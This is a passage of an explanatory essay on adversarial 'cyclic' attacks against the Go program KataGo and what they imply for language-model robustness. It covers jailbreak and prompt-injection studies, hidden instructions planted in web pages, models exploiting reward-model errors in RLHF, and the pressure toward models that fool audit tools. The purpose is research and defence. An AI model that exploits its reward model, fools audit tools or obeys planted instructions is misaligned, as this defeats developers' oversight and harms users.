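Gwern conceded the point but added that the attack on the transformer looked different from the original, so perhaps the original had depended on convolutions after all. Wu answered that it was still a ring attack, as was the atari attack, and that the exact form an adversary settles on means little. Rings differ in size, in how solidly their stones connect, in whether they enclose a safe space, and in whether the group inside is alive. These features combine into a vast number of cases, and an adversary that wins with one is under little pressure to find others.

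The researchers' wording changed in the same way. In a 2024 post they announced "several qualitatively new adversarial strategies", but in the abstract of their 2025 paper they describe most of the reliably effective attacks as "different realizations of the same overall class of cyclic attacks". On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they still count both the gift and atari attacks as qualitatively new, but only the gift attack works without a ring.

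This makes the results less alarming in one way, because KataGo does not seem to have a long list of unrelated weaknesses that searches keep finding. But it also makes the failure to fix the known weakness more striking, since a person has to learn the defence only once.

Gwern's balloon image does not quite fit the nine rounds, however, because the repairs accumulated. If each repair had only moved the weakness, later victims should have become vulnerable again to earlier adversaries. They didn't, probably because their training data still included games from every previous round. But each repair covered too few of the possible rings to remove the flaw.

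### Is self-play to blame?

With convolutions ruled out as a necessary cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents that are equally strong and evaluate positions the same way. If both sides misjudge rings, neither has an incentive to build one, and the error can persist indefinitely.

This is an argument by elimination. They did not train a Go program by another method to see whether the flaw disappeared, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the fault may lie in deep learning more generally. The ResTNet experiment gives some reason to doubt that self-play is the cause. Its convolutional network learned from human games, without self-play, and still misjudged rings badly. The comparison is rough because that network was much weaker than KataGo. But large rings are rare in human games as well as in self-play, so the result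 fits Wu's emphasis on missing examples better than it fits a fault peculiar to self-play.

The two explanations can also be combined. In self-play, a program generates its own training examples, and one that hasn't learned that rings are dangerous will rarely create them. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying methods that might find such gaps automatically. PSRO, for instance, keeps a population of strategies and trains new ones to beat mixtures of the old ones. DeepNash, which its makers used for the board game Stratego, is designed to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Stratego has far more possible games than Go, so Go's size alone need not rule the method out.

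### Are the programs superhuman?

The LessWrong post that prompted Wu's explanation argued that if strong human players can beat the best Go programs, those programs are probably not superhuman. One commenter objected that the people were using a strategy that another program had found using a large computing budget and unlimited access to KataGo. The commenter doubted that someone who found a trick by querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times would really have beaten Carlsen. Another commenter saw nothing odd in this, since anyone preparing to play Carlsen would study his games with a computer.

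Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for both average and worst-case play. In ordinary games KataGo is clearly stronger than people. The leading professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat it two games to one in 2026 without using the known exploits, but with a two-stone advantage. Tseng and colleagues use a stricter term, human-robust, for a system that is "not just sometimes but consistently superhuman", and none of the programs they tested qualifies.

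People also disagreed about whether the attacks were surprising. One of the 2022 researchers recalled that about half the people who commented on the project beforehand thought such a weakness extremely unlikely, and the other half thought it too obvious to need demonstrating. After the results appeared, a commenter on the post by Gleave and colleagues called the cyclic attack "a curiosity at best" and thought new training would almost certainly solve it. Another replied that anyone who believed this should predict when the vulnerabilities would disappear.

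New training had not solved the problem by May 2024, when KataGo released the latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo also released a larger network design that month, but they left it out because supporting it would have taken more engineering work. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo's more recent transformer networks play better and misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results against ring attacks.

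## What carries over to language models and safety-critical systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that if simple defences fail in Go, a game that should favour the defender, they will probably also fail where the system is weaker, the attacker has more options and robustness requires trade-offs. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* they conclude that robustness in "more open-ended real-world applications will likely be even more challenging".

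The argument from Go to language models assumes that Go is easier in the respects that matter. Go may be harder in at least one, because self-play gives a program less varied experience than a language model gets from text by millions of people. It is safer to conclude only that superhuman skill does not automatically bring robustness, as KataGo shows. Anyone who expects more capable language models to become robust on their own therefore needs a reason why language is different.

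*Nature* ran a news story about the study in July 2024, which *Scientific American* reprinted as *Can AI Be Superhuman?* Among outside researchers, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, called the study "some of the strongest evidence to date" that it is hard to make advanced models reliably behave as intended. Huan Zhang, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, said it raised a big question about how to build real-world agents that people can trust. Zhang was wary of concluding that humans keep some important mental advantage over AI, and thought the main lesson was that we don't fully understand the systems we build. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive and a senior author on the study, said that if researchers could not solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there was little near-term prospect of fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its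 rules.

### Attackers, accidents and helper systems

In their 2023 post, Gleave and colleagues thought it unwise to deploy AI in security-critical settings, such as automated trading, where someone may gain by making the system fail. They also urged serious caution in safety-critical settings, where a failure can hurt people even if nobody intended it.

The Go results support the first warning more directly, because KataGo's flaw rarely matters until an opponent sets out to exploit it. The second warning also requires inferring that other systems may, like KataGo, have learned shortcuts that fail in unusual conditions. A system in use will eventually meet conditions that its training lacked, but the Go experiments don't measure how often such accidents would happen.

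The post's third warning concerns AI systems that help train other AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the main model to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model overrates some kinds of bad answer, this training will tend to produce them. The main model then exploits the reward model's errors, as the Go adversary exploited KataGo's. This can happen without anyone intending an attack, because the training process searches for whatever scores highly.

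A longer FAR.AI essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), compares training methods by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. It rates the risk as high for RLHF and for schemes in which AI systems help people judge work too complex to check alone. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, because the model learns to match human examples instead of maximising a score, but this method stops at about human ability. Tools that only audit a finished model get the same rating, though if developers use the results to decide which training runs to keep, this creates some pressure towards models that fool the tools.

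These ratings are Tseng's subjective judgements, as are his odds that anyone will solve robustness. He counts it as solved as long as attackers cannot in practice cause a catastrophe. He gives a 20% chance of a solution before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, 45% for one afterwards, and 35% for none. He therefore favours "fault-tolerant" methods, which would still work when the helper has flaws.

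One commenter on the LessWrong version of the 2023 post thought that RLHF already had this tolerance. When the main model finds an exploit, people see the bad answers and rate them poorly, and the reward model learns from the correction. On this view, a vulnerable reward model only increases the number of human ratings needed for training, and companies already have good commercial reasons to reduce that number.

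Gleave largely agreed about ordinary RLHF. At worst, the model would move from one exploit to another, which would be "useless, but probably not that dangerous". But Gleave thought the extra ratings could become very expensive on some tasks, and that the correction would fail once the work was too complex for people to judge. A helper that flagged inputs it couldn't assess might avoid this problem. Gleave thought that would be hard to build, though probably easier than a fully robust helper.

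The Go experiments give each side some support. Once the defenders had a working attack, they could easily train against it, which the commenter's argument depends on. But they could always tell from the rules of Go who had lost, while a person who can't tell a good answer from a convincing bad one has no comparable way to know when a language model has failed.

### How a chatbot differs from a Go program

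The Go attackers could freely query a frozen victim. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can defend it in ways that the Go experiments left out, by limiting queries, looking for suspicious ones, closing accounts and retraining the model. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim during an attack and using "stateful" defences, which track earlier queries to detect someone searching for a weakness.

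In a comment on the 2023 post, Gwern doubted that monitoring would be easy, asking how OpenAI would notice one attacker's search among the billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that its models process each day. Gwern also worried that safety practices could help attackers. If developers check a model carefully and then keep it unchanged, attackers have a fixed target, whereas a rogue system that kept retraining itself would be harder to attack. Replacing a trusted model often would give attackers less of a fixed target, but developers would have to pay for the extra training and show that each new version was safe.

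Attackers can also practise on a different system. Gleave and colleagues concluded that access to a sufficiently similar system can be enough to develop an attack, because the original cyclic adversary won a few games against programs other than KataGo. A company's controls don't protect an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run in private, so such a model is about as exposed as KataGo was.

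The difference in training is harder to assess. If rings fool KataGo because they are rare in self-play, as KataGo's developer argues, language models might not share the flaw, since they learn first from human text. But a different kind of training may just produce different weaknesses. Human text has gaps too, and an attacker can write things that hardly anyone else would. Image classifiers learn from ordinary photographs, without self-play, and can still be fooled by changes too small for people to see.

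In other ways, language is harder to defend than Go. A chatbot's user can send any text, and a model that browses the web also reads pages written by strangers. Failure is harder to define, because people disagree about how much detail makes an answer dangerous. Defenders also have to avoid making the model refuse harmless requests.

Language models might still be more robust because of their size. Gwern speculated, based on theoretical work on image classifiers, that Go programs might need to be about a thousand times larger to lose most of their vulnerabilities. KataGo's networks have roughly 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and many language models have far more.

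### What larger models gain

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of model size directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Tseng joined the project in August 2024, a month after the paper's first version appeared, and ran many of the evaluations for the version that ICML published in 2025. The researchers used two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (500 million to 14 billion).

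Most of the tests turned the models into classifiers with two possible answers, for tasks such as recognising spam or deciding whether a film review was positive. The attacks added a short string of tokens to a text to make the model change its answer. Howe and colleagues counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, to avoid mistaking ordinary errors for a lack of robustness. They also measured how often attacks got Qwen2.5 chat models to answer harmful questions that the models had previously refused.

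Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably protect it from attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When models compared the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. Larger chat models resisted harmful requests more consistently, but they had already received safety training, so their size may not have been the only cause.

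Howe and colleagues varied model size, which is not quite the same as skill. The smallest Pythia model classified 98% of unattacked spam examples correctly and the largest 99%, so the spam results compare models about equally skilled at the task. These results show that extra parameters alone don't guarantee robustness. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer tests on Qwen2.5 chat models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, where larger size helped more against some attacks than others.

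Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each example took more to process.

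The researchers searched for new attack strings against each trained model, so the tests were adaptive. The classifiers therefore did better than the defended Go programs, at least against the kind of attack they had trained on. They had trained on strings at the end of a text. When the string came slightly earlier, larger models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably, although the researchers ran this test only once because of its cost. This loss of protection resembles KataGo's trouble with new kinds of ring.

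Howe and colleagues also measured whether attackers or defenders gained more from extra computing. Suppose a defender spends D on adversarial training, and an attacker needs A to succeed 2% of the time. In the spam task, the results roughly followed

A ∝ D^s, with s below 1

for every model size. Doubling D therefore multiplies A by 2^s, which is less than two. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only about 1.4 times as much computing after the defender had doubled theirs. Unlike the main Go percentages, this calculation compares the cost of attack with money spent on defence alone, and it still favours the attacker.

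However, the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If that trend continued, a large enough model with enough adversarial training would take more compute to attack than to defend. This is a reason for hope, but it extrapolates well beyond the models in the study, and the defender did worse against attacks that the model had not trained on.

### More time to reason

Language models can also use more computation when they answer. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps first, and letting them write more is loosely comparable to giving KataGo more visits. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried this on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training for the tasks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled.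 In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained hidden instructions to output a particular word.

In many of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning helped less reliably with harmful requests. It helps a model apply a clear rule but cannot settle what a vague rule means, and attackers could sometimes find a wording that made it unclear whether an answer would break the rules.

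In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found much the same in 12 open models. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 tokens to 16,000, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of the unwanted instructions planted in its input to about 75%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

The result reversed when they examined the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. For a model called R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of unsafe content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance of at least one such token in L tokens is at least

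1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. How dangerous a failure is depends on the attacker's aim. A secret has leaked once it appears in visible reasoning, but a bad instruction may do no harm if the model considers it and then rejects it.

Extra reasoning may also help most when a model is already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tests this idea on models that handle both images and text, and finds that those with more adversarial training gain more from extra computation at answer time. In Go, extra search also helped the networks trained on cyclic positions more than the undefended one, although the networks faced different adversaries.

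### Training attacker and defender together

In the nine rounds of Go training, the victim and adversary took turns learning. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026, first released December 2025) trained an attacker and a defender at the same time. The attacker model rewrites a request without changing its basic meaning, the defender model answers it, and a third model judges which of two attempts is better. The attacker and defender both learn from the result, so neither faces a fixed opponent for long.

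Paulus and colleagues rewarded the attacker for getting the defender to comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. If they had rewarded it whenever the defender did badly, it could have won by making the defender produce gibberish. They also used separate models for the attacker and defender. They argue that using one model in both roles, as an earlier method did, mixes up the two aims.

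The table gives the share of harmful requests on which attacks succeeded, before and after the joint training. The first row covers attacks with fixed prompts. PAIR, TAP and GCG are automated methods that adapt their attacks to the model being tested.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after | Llama3.1-8B, before | Llama3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed HarmBench prompts | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
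| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |

The models stayed about as capable on most general tests. The share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that Llama answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on one set, but rose slightly on another. Qwen's failure rate on another collection of fixed prompts was 8.5% when both it and the attacker learned, and 16.6% when Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from improving.

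These large gains count against a strong reading of Gleave's forecast, because they show that developers can make jailbreaks much rarer even when the attack adapts. But roughly one GCG attack in four still succeeded. GCG often produces strings that people can't read, and Paulus and colleagues had trained only against readable attacks. They also ran the adaptive methods at their default settings. Training a new attacker at length against the finished defender, as in Go, would be a harder test.

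### Safeguards around deployed models

Companies can add protections outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers. Tseng coauthored a 2025 study, listed on Tseng's FAR.AI page, which found that several layers of such safeguards can still leave serious gaps. FAR.AI also tests companies' models before and after release. On its page *AI Security & Red-Teaming*, FAR.AI says this work has helped several developers improve their safeguards, but it gives no success rates. A frozen Go program could not receive this kind of repair.

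Developers cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded. In 2026 Tseng and coauthors released TamperBench, a common set of tests for how well the safety training of open-weight models withstands deliberate modification.
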